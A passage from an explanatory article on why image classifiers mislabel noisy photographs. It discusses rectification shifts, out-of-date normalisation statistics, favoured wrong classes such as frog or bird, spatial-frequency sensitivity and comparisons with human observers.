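| s | s | 1.08s |
| 3s | 3s | 3.00s |

Strong edges keep their average response, while areas with no edges start to produce one. This reduces the contrast between the two.

Averaging can't remove the shift. Suppose a later layer averages the responses at 64 positions on the door, far enough apart that they share no pixels. The average is 0 without noise and 0.085, give or take about 0.015, with it. Averaging cancels most of the random fluctuation but leaves the shift, so the next layer gets much the same input as it would from a door covered in faint edges. Averaging over 64 pixels made the patch comparison in the first section very reliable, but that averaging came before any rectification, not after it.

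Pooling can make this worse. If a pooling step keeps the largest of four independent responses from the smooth area, the average rises from 0.4s to about s. Neighbouring filters overlap and share some of their noise, so the real increase would be smaller.

The next layer passes the shift on. *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021) explains that rectified values have a positive average and the weights leading to any one channel almost never average exactly zero, so the channel's output moves up or down as a whole. The paper is about ordinary signals in networks, not noisy photographs, but the arithmetic is the same. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) reports a related effect in untrained residual networks, where the square of the average response grows in proportion to depth.

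A shift of this kind can cause many more errors than scattering. For the photograph at d = 0.1 with σ = 0.05, scattering alone causes 2.3% errors. If the noise also shifted the margin by the equivalent of 0.12 towards truck, the average noisy copy would be 0.02 beyond the boundary, and about 66% of copies would be errors. A majority vote over copies with fresh noise would then also give the wrong answer.

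### Normalisation with out-of-date statistics

Many networks have a step that is meant to keep internal responses in a standard range, and noise can upset it. *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced the usual version. For each filter, the network takes the responses over all positions in a batch of training pictures, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

z′ = (z − mean) / (standard deviation)

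It then applies a learned scale and offset, and rectifies the result. After training, the network normally uses stored averages from training instead of computing these statistics from the current pictures, so its answer for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

The stored means and standard deviations come from the training photographs, so they don't fit noisy images if those photographs were clean. Suppose a filter in a middle layer had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40 in training, and noise shifts its mean to 0.30. Subtracting the old mean leaves an average of 0.10, and dividing by 0.40 gives 0.25. Later layers learned to work with an average of 0, but now receive an average of 0.25 across the whole picture. Noise also spreads out the filter's responses more than the stored standard deviation allows for.

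This explanation is easy to test by replacing the stored statistics without changing any weights. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, re-estimated the statistics from as few as 32 corrupted pictures. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet photographs with fifteen kinds of corruption, this raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from 39.2% to 48.7%. It also raised accuracy from 58.1% to 63.3% for models that other researchers had already made more robust. These averages include blur, fog and other corruptions, so they don't show how much accuracy improved on noisy pictures.

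*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) describes a similar method that blends the stored statistics with new ones, which helps when there are too few new pictures for a reliable estimate. Across 25 network designs, it often lowered a standard error score by around ten points. Neither method needs the correct labels of the new pictures.

Part of the damage is therefore a systematic shift that a fairly simple correction can undo. A 50-layer residual network usually scores about 76% on clean ImageNet photographs, so the new statistics recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy it had lost to the corruptions. Out-of-date statistics also can't explain why AlexNet and VGG-16 did so badly in the Tübingen noise test, because both designs are older than batch normalisation. Noise can still shift their responses, though, because they use rectification.

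The correction also gives the network a set of pictures with the same corruption, which it doesn't have in the usual test. The person in Ho-Phuoc's noise test, who saw a single noise level throughout, had a similar advantage, but the people in Tübingen didn't.

### Eighteen hundred noisy copies of every photograph

The margin formula gives a probability for each photograph, and measuring that probability takes many noisy copies of the photograph. In *Analyzing the Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks against Image Degradation*, Habibi Aghdam, Jahani Heravi and Puig (2016) made 1,800 copies of each test photograph, 150 at each of twelve noise levels. The levels ran from σ = 1 to σ = 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.004 to 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale.

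Habibi Aghdam and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 78.95% of the clean photographs and 64.36% of all the noisy copies. It misclassified some copies even at σ = 1, where the noise is hardly visible. The researchers conclude that the margins between classes are slim, or that small changes in the network's input can change its output steeply.

The errors at σ = 1 are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The network got about 21% of the photographs wrong with no noise at all, and it will also get most of their noisy copies at σ = 1 wrong. The charts mark these photographs in the same red as those that noise pushed across a boundary. With 150 copies per photograph, even a rare error is likely to turn up. By the linear formula, noise at this level pushes a photograph 0.01 from a boundary across it in only about one copy in 190, yet the chance of at least one error among its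 150 copies is about 56%.

The paper also contains pictures of a "minimum noise" that changes the label while remaining almost invisible. An evolutionary algorithm produced this noise by repeatedly altering and recombining candidate patterns, favouring small ones that gave the wrong class a narrow lead, so the noise is not random. The pictures show how close the boundary is in a well-chosen direction, but not how often random noise would cross it.

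The same procedure had very different effects on other datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.98% to 98.51%, compared with a drop of almost 15 points on CIFAR-10. Habibi Aghdam and colleagues describe the drop in performance as drastic and especially obvious for MNIST, which does not match their own figures. Gaussian noise at these levels seems to leave most digits far from any boundary, as might be expected for bright strokes on a dark background.

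They also trained five CIFAR-10 networks separately and combined them. The combination classified 67.88% of the noisy copies correctly, only 3.5 points more than the single network. If noise pushed images across each network's boundaries in unrelated places, combining the networks should have cancelled more of the errors. The small gain suggests that separately trained networks tend to fail in the same way. A shift common to all of them would cause this, and so would photographs that are hard for any network of this kind. The single network's errors were also concentrated heavily in one class, which is easier to explain by a shift than by even scattering.

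### What noise does to the classes inside a newer network

More recently, Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, looked directly at the internal responses of a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and compares them with each other instead of sliding filters over it. They recorded its responses at the last of its twelve main layers to 200 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20 from each class. Then they linked photographs whose responses were similar enough and counted the resulting clusters. If the network separates the classes perfectly, there should be ten clusters, each containing one class.

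They repeated this with pictures from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the dataset. The figures are averages over three samples of photographs.

| | Clean | Strongest Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 68.3% |
| Number of clusters | 33 | 128 |
| Average share of a class in its largest cluster | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Share of photographs that match their cluster's majority class | 0.96 | 0.95 |

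Athreya and Rosen conclude that noise splits the classes into fragments and doesn't merge them. The fragmentation is clear, and it shows that in this network the noise must have moved photographs of the same class in different ways, because a common shift alone would tend to keep them together.

The evidence that classes don't merge is much weaker. With 128 clusters for 200 photographs, the average cluster has fewer than two members, and a cluster of one always matches its own majority class. The paper proves that splitting clusters can never lower this measure. Here it stays near 0.95 even though the network mislabels almost a third of the pictures.

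Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, the clusters of different classes merged sooner than on clean pictures as the similarity threshold was relaxed, yet the transformer still got 91.5% right. The strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C has the same nominal level, so the level alone doesn't explain the gap between 91.5% and 68.3%. The gap may arise because CIFAR-10-C adds its noise to the small originals, and enlarging them for the transformer turns each speck into a block several pixels wide. Noise added after the enlargement would be much finer and easier to average away.

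At σ = 0.1, a 50-layer convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 63.0%, a far larger loss than the transformer's. The transformer normalises each picture using that picture's own responses, so it doesn't rely on stored statistics that may not match noisy pictures. But the two networks also differed in design and training, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. In the transformer, most classes remained distinguishable at this noise level, but some that look alike began to overlap, including cats with dogs and automobiles with trucks.

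## Why does a noisy car become a truck, a frog or a bird?

Noise can make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a car in two ways. It can push the photograph across a nearby decision boundary into a class that resembles cars, such as truck. It can also raise the score of one class on almost every picture, so that cars, ships and horses all get the same wrong label. That class may not resemble a car at all. In experiments, it was frog for some networks and bird for others.

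### Truck is the usual mistake even without noise

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often a classifier gives each label to pictures of each class. The MatConvNet software library includes code for a small CIFAR-10 network that labels about 80% of clean test photographs correctly. The table shows how two versions of this network labelled the 1,000 cars among those photographs. One version used dropout, which sets randomly chosen responses to zero during training.

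| Label given to a clean photograph of a car | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 869 | 905 |
| Truck | 58 | 55 |
| Ship | 25 | 19 |
| Airplane | 21 | 10 |
| Frog | 7 | 6 |
| Bird | 7 | 2 |
| Any other animal | 13 | 3 |

Of the cars the network mislabels, it labels 44% "truck" in one version and 58% in the other. It labels a few clean cars "frog" and eight or nine times as many "truck".

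The network confuses cars and trucks in both directions. Without dropout it labelled about 60 trucks "automobile", and with dropout it labelled 56 that way, almost the same as the number of cars it labelled "truck". In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found this symmetry throughout the confusion matrix of a 56-layer residual network, ResNet-56. They suggest that networks confuse classes that share similar features, which would explain why the errors are about equally common in both directions.

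People can also mistake a car for a truck, since a van or a large SUV has much the same outline as a truck in a picture 32 pixels wide. Ho-Phuoc's students confused other pairs of similar classes even without noise.

The formula for a flat boundary shows why weak noise should mostly turn cars into trucks. Suppose a photograph of a car is 0.1 from the boundary with truck and 0.2 from the boundary with frog. The chance that noise carries it across each boundary is then:

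| Noise level | Across the truck boundary | Across the frog boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.003% | about 700 |
| σ = 0.10 | 15.9% | 2.3% | about 7 |
| σ = 0.20 | 30.9% | 15.9% | about 2 |

As the noise gets stronger, unlikely labels become more common relative to "truck", even though the noise isn't biased toward any class. But "frog" never becomes more common than "truck" as long as the frog boundary is farther away than the truck boundary. If a network labels more noisy cars "frog" than "truck", something besides random scattering is probably making "frog" more likely.

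Some evidence suggests that networks keep confusing cars with trucks when pictures are noisy. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared a network's confusion matrices for clean CIFAR-10 photographs with those for photographs corrupted by Gaussian noise, blur and snow. The network confused mostly the same pairs each time, including automobiles with trucks, airplanes with ships and cats with dogs. Athreya and Rosen's transformer also began to confuse automobiles with trucks at σ = 0.1.

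However, Jang and Chung's matrices include errors caused by class imbalance as well as by noise. The researchers re-estimated the network's normalisation statistics from the test pictures and deliberately included far more pictures of some classes than of others. The new statistics fit the common classes too closely, so the network tends to give pictures from those classes the labels of similar, rarer ones. These confusions became more pronounced as the imbalance increased. The experiment therefore supports the claim that networks are still likely to confuse similar classes under noise, but we can't use it to estimate how many noisy cars an ordinary network would label "truck".

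### One answer for many different pictures

Benz and colleagues also tested ResNet-56 on the noisy photographs in CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on clean photographs to 41.6% with Gaussian noise. (They list eight accuracies for nine conditions, but 41.6% is the noise result if the list is otherwise in order.) The network assigned many pictures from other classes to "class 7", and its accuracy on class 7 itself was strikingly high. Class 7 is frog, since Benz and colleagues number cat as 4 and dog as 6, and the dataset's classes are in alphabetical order.

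High accuracy on frogs can come from answering "frog" too often as well as from recognising noisy frogs. A network that labelled every picture "frog" would get all the frogs right. ResNet-56 did not go that far. Its overall accuracy was 41.6%, so it must have averaged at least 35% on the other nine classes. Even if all its errors were "frog", that label would have made up no more than about 68% of its answers.

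These errors go mostly in one direction, unlike the confusion between cars and trucks. The networks label many pictures of other things "frog" but mislabel few frogs. A network can have a slight bias of this kind before anyone adds noise. The MatConvNet network with dropout labelled about 1,110 clean photographs "frog", although only 1,000 showed frogs. It labelled 68 cats as frogs but only 28 frogs as cats.

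Some researchers have tested networks on noise alone, with no photograph. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all such pictures "bird". Dai got the same result after retraining the network from different random starting weights, and also with other designs, including VGG-16. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports the labels that four more CIFAR-10 networks gave to random noise, all of them "cat" or "bird".

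Other datasets produce the same behaviour. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave a million white-noise images to a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The network was 99.2% accurate on real digits but labelled most of the noise "8". In the Tübingen experiments, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle" under strong uniform noise, as two older networks had in the group's earlier test.

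| Network | Trained on | Test pictures | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | Photographs with Gaussian noise | Frog |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | Noise alone | Bird (100%) |
| ResNet-18, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Noise alone | Bird (nearly all) |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | Noise alone | Cat (100%) |
| PyramidNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | Noise alone | Cat (95%), bird (5%) |
| DiaResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | Noise alone | Cat (77%), bird (23%) |
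| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | Photographs with strong uniform noise | Bottle (almost all) |
| Small network | MNIST | Noise alone | 8 (most) |

The top row is the most relevant to the noisy car. Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C goes no higher than σ = 0.10, so the photographs still contained much information about the object. The tests with noise alone show which class a network predicts most often when there is no photograph, but that class may be different when part of a photograph is still visible.

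People don't seem to have a fallback answer of this kind. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* measures how evenly an observer's answers are spread across sixteen categories, from 0 bits if every answer is the same to 4 bits if the observer uses all sixteen equally often. People's answers stayed close to 4 bits as the pictures got worse, while the networks' answers became concentrated in fewer categories.

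### Is there a class that noise looks like?

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 don't all classify random noise as a frog, as they should if noise simply resembled frogs more than anything else in that dataset. The four networks in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* were all given random noise, and DenseNet-40 always classified it as a cat while ResNet-56 always classified it as a bird. Two networks with the same ResNet-56 design also favoured different classes, but they were given different pictures, so that comparison alone isn't decisive.

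The class that a network tends to choose for distorted images depends on the type of distortion as well as the network. ResNet-152 tended to choose "bottle" for images with uniform noise but "dog" or "bird" for images with phase noise, which breaks a picture into wave patterns and shifts each by a random amount.

Still, the choice isn't arbitrary, since the CIFAR-10 networks in the table all favoured frog, bird or cat rather than a vehicle. Dai concluded from the repeated answer "bird" that the preference probably comes from the dataset. The other results suggest that the dataset limits the likely answers, while the network's design or training run determines which one it favours.

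The wrong label also depends on which labels the network can choose from. Dai trained one network to tell only cats from dogs, and it labelled every noise picture "cat". Another, trained only on planes and dogs, labelled 99.7% of them "plane". The network with all ten classes favoured "bird" over both of those labels. The cat-and-dog network also labelled 81.4% of clean car photographs "cat", so its preference wasn't specific to noise. Of the eight unfamiliar classes that Dai tried, horses were the only one it didn't mostly label "cat".

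### Where the favoured class gets its lead

A class must have a consistent lead to get the highest score on almost every noisy picture. Suppose the difference between the frog and truck scores follows a bell curve across noisy pictures. If the average difference is zero, the frog score is higher only half the time. For it to be higher 95% of the time, its average lead must be about 1.6 standard deviations. Random variation between pictures can't produce that lead, so something in the network must raise the frog score, or lower the others, on nearly all of them.

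#### A high constant in the final layer

The last layer adds a constant, called a bias term, to the weighted sum for each class. If noise left all the weighted sums close to zero, the class with the highest constant would win every time. Dai thought of this explanation but rejected it after finding that bird did not have the highest constant and that the weighted sums for noise pictures weren't small.

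#### Drift towards a constant output

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a broader version of the same idea. The paper found that as pictures become less like the training data, a network's output often moves towards the best answer possible without the picture. For an ordinary classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training set. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures in each class, so the output should move towards 10% for every class. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with increasingly noisy photographs of automobiles.

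Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers. As the noise increased, the part of each layer's response that depends on the picture weakened, because the noisy responses no longer matched the patterns that the next layer's weights pick up. The constants in the later layers then made up more of the output. When they calculated the network's output from those constants alone, it was close to each class's share of the training data.

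Dai's check doesn't rule this out because it covered only the constants in the last layer. Constants in earlier layers also feed into the last layer's weighted sums, so those sums can be large even when hardly any information from the picture gets through. Testing the idea in Dai's networks would require finding out whether the inputs to the last layer are nearly the same for all noise pictures.

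The drift leads towards equal probabilities for all ten classes, which makes small advantages more important. If frog ends up at 11% and the other nine classes at about 9.9% each, the network's answer is "frog" every time. The drift could therefore explain how a slight preference for frog decides almost every answer, but something else has to create that preference, because the drift doesn't lead towards any one class.

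ResNet-152's answer of "bottle" doesn't fit this explanation. If the network had given all 1,000 ImageNet classes nearly equal probabilities, the Tübingen scoring rule would have made its answer "dog", because so many of the classes are dog breeds.

#### Noise that passes for texture

A network might also treat the speckle as a real feature of the object. As described above, rectification turns noise into a steady extra response from filters that detect fine detail. A class whose score increases with those responses would score higher on every noisy picture, whatever it showed.

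Kang and colleagues found a possible example among the exceptions to their rule. They had trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces. When they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values, the network's internal responses became stronger instead of weaker, and its age estimates rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. With blurred faces, its output drifted towards the constant as usual.

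By analogy, a CIFAR-10 network might associate speckle with a frog's skin or with the leaves and gravel around it. Like the wrinkle explanation, this is a guess. But it would account for a steady lead, and it allows networks to differ, since one might learn to use fine texture mainly for frogs and another mainly for birds. If it is right, making the grain of the noise coarser without changing σ should weaken the preference or move it to a different class.

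Borji and Lin's experiments show that networks respond to chance resemblances in noise. They gave a CIFAR-10 network a million noise pictures, sorted them by the label the network gave them and averaged each group. To a person, the ten averages didn't look like the classes. But when Borji and Lin labelled each test photograph according to the average it matched best, 23.7% of the labels were correct. Guessing would get 10%, and using averages of the real training photographs got 28.7%. The noise pictures that the network labelled "bird" must have had slightly more in common with birds than the others did. This helps explain why one noise picture gets a different label from another, but not why most of them get the same label.

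#### A class for leftovers

*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* suggests that cat and bird serve as a "complementary class". Cats and birds appear in many shapes and postures, so a network may have trouble finding features that identify them and may learn to use one of these labels for images that don't fit any other class. Dai's cat-and-dog network did something similar when it labelled most pictures of other things "cat".

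The confusion matrices for clean images offer a rough check. Cat and bird are among the harder classes for the MatConvNet network, which recognised only 61.8% of cats and 74.7% of birds without dropout. But a leftover class should also collect more than its share of difficult clean pictures, and the network used the label "cat" only about 970 times and "bird" about 1,000 times, when there were 1,000 photographs of each. Frog also fits poorly, because it was one of the easier classes, with 85.5% correct. Nobody tested this network on noise, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

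#### Something odd about the photographs

Dai also considered whether bird photographs are unusual. Their pixel values might vary so widely that random noise falls within their range, or birds might often appear against backgrounds that resemble noise. Dai grouped the original photographs by similarity and found nothing special about the birds, but did not test the idea about backgrounds. An explanation based on either property would also have to account for why DenseNet-40, trained on the same dataset, never predicted "bird".

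A steady response to fine texture seems to me the most promising of these explanations for the lead, and the drift could make a small lead decisive.

  Nobody has yet shown that this is what turns noisy cars into frogs.

### How confident is the wrong answer?

The drift and texture explanations predict different levels of confidence in the wrong answers. A network that drifts towards equal probabilities should have little confidence in them, while one that treats speckle as a sign of frogs could give "frog" a very high probability.

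There is evidence for both. Kang and colleagues measured how far the output for each picture was from the constant, and found that the distance shrank as the pictures became less familiar. This held for CIFAR-10-C and seven other datasets, so low confidence on strange pictures seems to be common. Perturbations computed to deceive a network instead moved its output farther from the constant.

The Tübingen researchers measured how evenly their three ImageNet networks spread probability over the 1,000 classes. The networks generally became less confident as the pictures got worse. But with uniform noise, all three became more confident again at some of the higher noise levels, while giving only a few classes as answers. ResNet-152, the network that answered "bottle", was consistently more confident than the other two.

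So a low probability can be a useful warning that the picture is too noisy, but a high one doesn't guarantee that the label is right. Neither measurement shows how often a network is right when it gives a label a probability of, say, 90%. Measuring this property, called calibration, for noisy cars would require comparing the network's probabilities with its error rate at each noise level.

The researchers also tried to make a network's answers as varied as people's. They flattened the probabilities of a 50-layer residual network and sampled its answers from them. At a noise width of 0.10, matching the spread of human answers cut the network's accuracy to below 10%, while people scored about 75%. So people's answers are varied because they recognise many of the objects, and adding randomness to a network doesn't reproduce that.

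Kang and colleagues also trained a network with a way to refuse. It learned to predict a reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Without looking at the picture, the expected reward for naming any one of the ten classes is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so declining is the better choice. As the noise on photographs of cars increased, this network's predictions moved towards those values and it declined more often. A standard classifier that the researchers tested on the same task almost never declined.

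### A test that would separate the two kinds of error

A confusion matrix for a single noise level can be misleading. If a network labels 25% of noisy cars "frog", that may look like a confusion between cars and frogs, when the network in fact labels 25% of everything "frog". The way to find out is to compare cars with the other classes, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "frog" |
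|---|---|---|
| Noisy cars | 18% | 25% |
| Average for the other eight classes | 4% | 24% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 14 | 1 |

The other eight classes leave out cars and the class named in the column. In this example, the classifier mislabels cars as "frog" more often than as "truck". Most of the "truck" errors depend on the picture showing a car, but almost none of the "frog" errors do.

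An experimenter could make this comparison at noise levels from σ = 0.02 to 0.10 in steps of 0.02, using only photographs that the network labels correctly without noise and several fresh draws of noise for each. Confusion between similar classes should appear at the lowest levels and stay roughly symmetrical, with about as many trucks labelled as cars as cars labelled as trucks. If a class is over-predicted, the network should mislabel pictures from all the other classes as that class, but mislabel few of the class's own pictures.

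The confusion matrix for clean images provides a baseline. Without dropout, the MatConvNet network misclassified 131 of 1,000 cars. If noise raised the number of errors to 400 without changing the mix of wrong labels, about 177 cars would be labelled as trucks and 21 as frogs. Many more frog labels would suggest that the noise had created or strengthened a bias toward that label.

Repeating the test with several training runs would show whether the favoured class changes between runs. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics would show how much of the preference comes from outdated statistics. If outdated statistics are the main cause, the excess of frogs should shrink while many of the trucks remain.

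The experiment would also need human labels for the same noisy cars, to exclude pictures in which people no longer see a car. Those labels would show how often people answer "truck" and whether they do so for the same cars as the network.

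## How coarse or fine is the detail that people and classifiers use?

A photograph of a car contains patterns of many sizes. The body is one large shape against the background, while a strip of chrome trim may be a single pixel wide. It takes much less random noise to hide fine patterns than coarse ones, so how well a person or classifier recognizes a noisy image should depend partly on which patterns they need.

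### Wave patterns in a small photograph

Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is, in light-dark cycles across the image. Stripes that go from light to dark twice between the left and right edges have a frequency of 2 cycles per image. A calculation called the Fourier transform splits any image into wave patterns like these, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. Adding the waves together gives back the original image.

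In a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car, a light body above a dark road makes a pattern of about 1 cycle per image, and two wheels 12 pixels apart make one of about 2.7. Thin trim, sharp window edges and the grain of the road need waves of roughly 8 to 16 cycles. A row of 32 pixels can't hold anything finer than 16, because each cycle takes at least one light pixel and one dark one. (Diagonal patterns can go a little higher.)

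In most photographs, the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that power, the square of a wave's strength, falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. Doubling the frequency therefore leaves about a quarter of the power. White noise, which has a separate random value for every pixel, has the same average power at every frequency. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that CIFAR-10 photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has its power spread evenly across frequencies.

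Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio at 2 cycles per image is 16, meaning that the photograph has 16 times as much power there as the noise. At any other frequency the ratio is then

S/N = 16 × (2/f)²

which gives 4 at 4 cycles, 1 at 8 cycles and 0.25 at 16. The wheels stand out clearly, but in the finest detail the noise is four times as powerful as the photograph. Doubling σ quadruples the power of the noise, so the two would then be equal at 4 cycles instead of 8. The 1/f² rule describes an average over many photographs, and a car with a bright grille would keep more fine detail than it predicts.

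Fine patterns also contain most of the noise, because there are so many more of them. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 wave components in each colour channel, and only about 200 of them have frequencies of 8 cycles or less. Around 80% of the power of white noise is therefore in patterns finer than that. (Some experiments use noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels, which has more of its power in coarse patterns.)

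### Averaging and subtracting neighbouring pixels

An observer can remove much of this noise by replacing each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its mean. This divides the noise's standard deviation by √16, from σ = 0.05 to 0.0125, and shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 blocks. A car 24 pixels wide still covers six blocks, enough to show its rough outline but not its trim. The noise reduction depends on taking the mean, so pooling steps that keep the largest response don't provide it.

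A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour keeps the noise, which has a spread of about 0.07 in the difference, as with the two-pixel rule in the first section. If the brightness along the side of the car rises smoothly from 0.3 to 0.7 over 16 pixels, neighbouring pixels differ by 0.025, about a third of the noise in their difference. Neighbouring blocks differ by 0.1, almost six times the noise in theirs.

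The table shows how the two filters affect vertical stripes of different frequencies in a 32-pixel picture. The last two columns give the strength of the stripes after filtering, relative to their original strength.

| Cycles per image | Signal-to-noise ratio in the example | After averaging 4 by 4 pixels | After subtracting neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 91% | 39% |
| 4 | 4 | 65% | 77% |
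| 8 | 1 | 0% | 141% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0% | 200% |

Neither filter improves the signal-to-noise ratio at any single frequency, because it changes the strength of the photograph and the noise by the same factor. But averaging keeps mainly the frequencies at which the photograph is stronger, while subtraction keeps mainly those at which the noise is stronger. A network can learn either kind of filter, and training only on clean photographs doesn't discourage subtraction, because fine detail in a clean photograph is weak but reliable.

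### Detail that people can hardly see

Yin and colleagues tested how well a classifier can label pictures from fine detail alone. They removed the coarse waves from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on what was left. It chose the correct label out of 1,000 for more than half of the test pictures. The researchers describe the remaining detail as nearly invisible to people, and they had to rescale the pixel values to show it in print. A network given only the coarsest waves still labelled more than 30% of pictures correctly, though they looked like blobs of colour.

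In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested an 18-layer residual network that had trained on complete CIFAR-10 photographs, so it was not forced to rely on fine detail alone. They split test photographs into a coarse part, with waves up to 12 cycles per image, and a fine part, with everything above that. They show eight photographs that the network labelled correctly from the complete picture and from the fine part, but wrongly from the coarse part. To a person, the coarse part looks almost identical to the original, and the fine part is barely visible.

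In the worked example, the signal-to-noise ratio has already dropped to 0.44 at 12 cycles. White noise could therefore easily destroy the detail that decides the network's answer for pictures like the eight photographs, while leaving most of what a person sees. But Wang and colleagues chose those photographs to illustrate their point, so we can't tell from them how common such pictures are. They found far fewer examples when they divided pictures by a different mathematical method.

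They also trained networks on only the coarse part or only the fine part of each photograph, then tested them on complete photographs. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Frequency dividing the parts (cycles per image) | Trained on the coarse part | Trained on the fine part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence that the fine detail in CIFAR-10 is useless. Wang and colleagues' networks had learned from fine detail and were then tested on strong coarse patterns they had not seen before, which may have caused errors. This may explain why the scores seem to contradict Yin and colleagues, whose network did well on fine detail when trained and tested on the same kind of filtered picture.

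In ordinary training, networks seem to learn coarse patterns first. After one pass through the training photographs, the network could label about 40% of them correctly from waves of up to 4 cycles. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network learns finer patterns later, as training reduces its errors on the remaining photographs.

### Which frequencies disturb a classifier?

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and counting the errors. Every wave had the same total power, so the frequencies could be compared fairly. A wide residual network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The test doesn't imitate white noise, because each wave was much stronger than any single wave in ordinary grain. Each typically changed the pixel values by about 0.125 in one regular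 pattern, so the pictures had visible stripes.

The result also may not hold for other networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and design.

Yin and colleagues tested this more directly by controlling which frequencies a network receives. They put a filter in front of a 50-layer residual network, trained the network with the filter in place, and tested it on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise. The noise results are averages over the benchmark's noise strengths.

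| Filter in front of the network | Clean photographs | Gaussian noise | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 44.9% | 31.3 |
| Removes fine detail | 70.8% | 49.0% | 21.9 |
| Removes coarse detail | 75.0% | 39.8% | 35.2 |

Removing fine detail reduced the loss by about 30%, so fine detail is part of the reason noise hurts this network. But the loss was still almost 22 points. White noise also has power at low frequencies, and the network remained sensitive to it there.

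A wide residual network that received only coarse detail (waves of up to about 7 cycles per image) labelled 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 96.3% for one that received unfiltered images. On photographs with shot noise, the network limited to coarse detail was more accurate, at 74.5% compared with 67.7%.

### Masking one band at a time

None of these experiments measured people, although a method for doing so had existed long before. *The visual filter mediating letter identification* (Solomon and Pelli, 1994) took the method from research on hearing and adapted it to reading. The experimenter adds noise from a narrow band of frequencies to a letter, measures how much noise a person can tolerate, and repeats this for other bands. The person probably relies on a band if even weak noise in it makes the letter unreadable, and can do without a band if strong noise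 in it makes no difference.

Researchers usually measure the width of such a band in octaves. One octave is a doubling of frequency, so a two-octave band extends from one frequency to four times that frequency. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002) report in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision* that the band for letters in Solomon and Pelli's results is about two octaves wide. Chung and her colleagues also asked whether explaining such results requires separate narrow filters in the visual system. The width of a band describes how noise affects a person's performance, and more than one mechanism could produce the same width.

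In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used masking to compare 14 people with 76 networks. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from sixteen categories, including car, truck and bird, and cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels. Like the Tübingen group, they converted the photographs to greyscale and lowered the contrast, here to 20%. Then they added Gaussian noise from one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The noise had four strengths, from σ = 0.02 to σ = 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, and some pictures had none.

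The participants worked online and had no time limit. For each band, the researchers estimated the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the seven results. They defined the observer's bandwidth as the width of the curve at half its height.

The people's band was 1.00 octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves (the top frequency is about five times the bottom) for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves (more than sixty times) for a residual network trained on optimised perturbations. Noise at frequencies above and below the human band therefore disrupted the networks while people could still recognise the object. The paper's summary that the networks' bands are two to four times as wide as the human one leaves out the widest.

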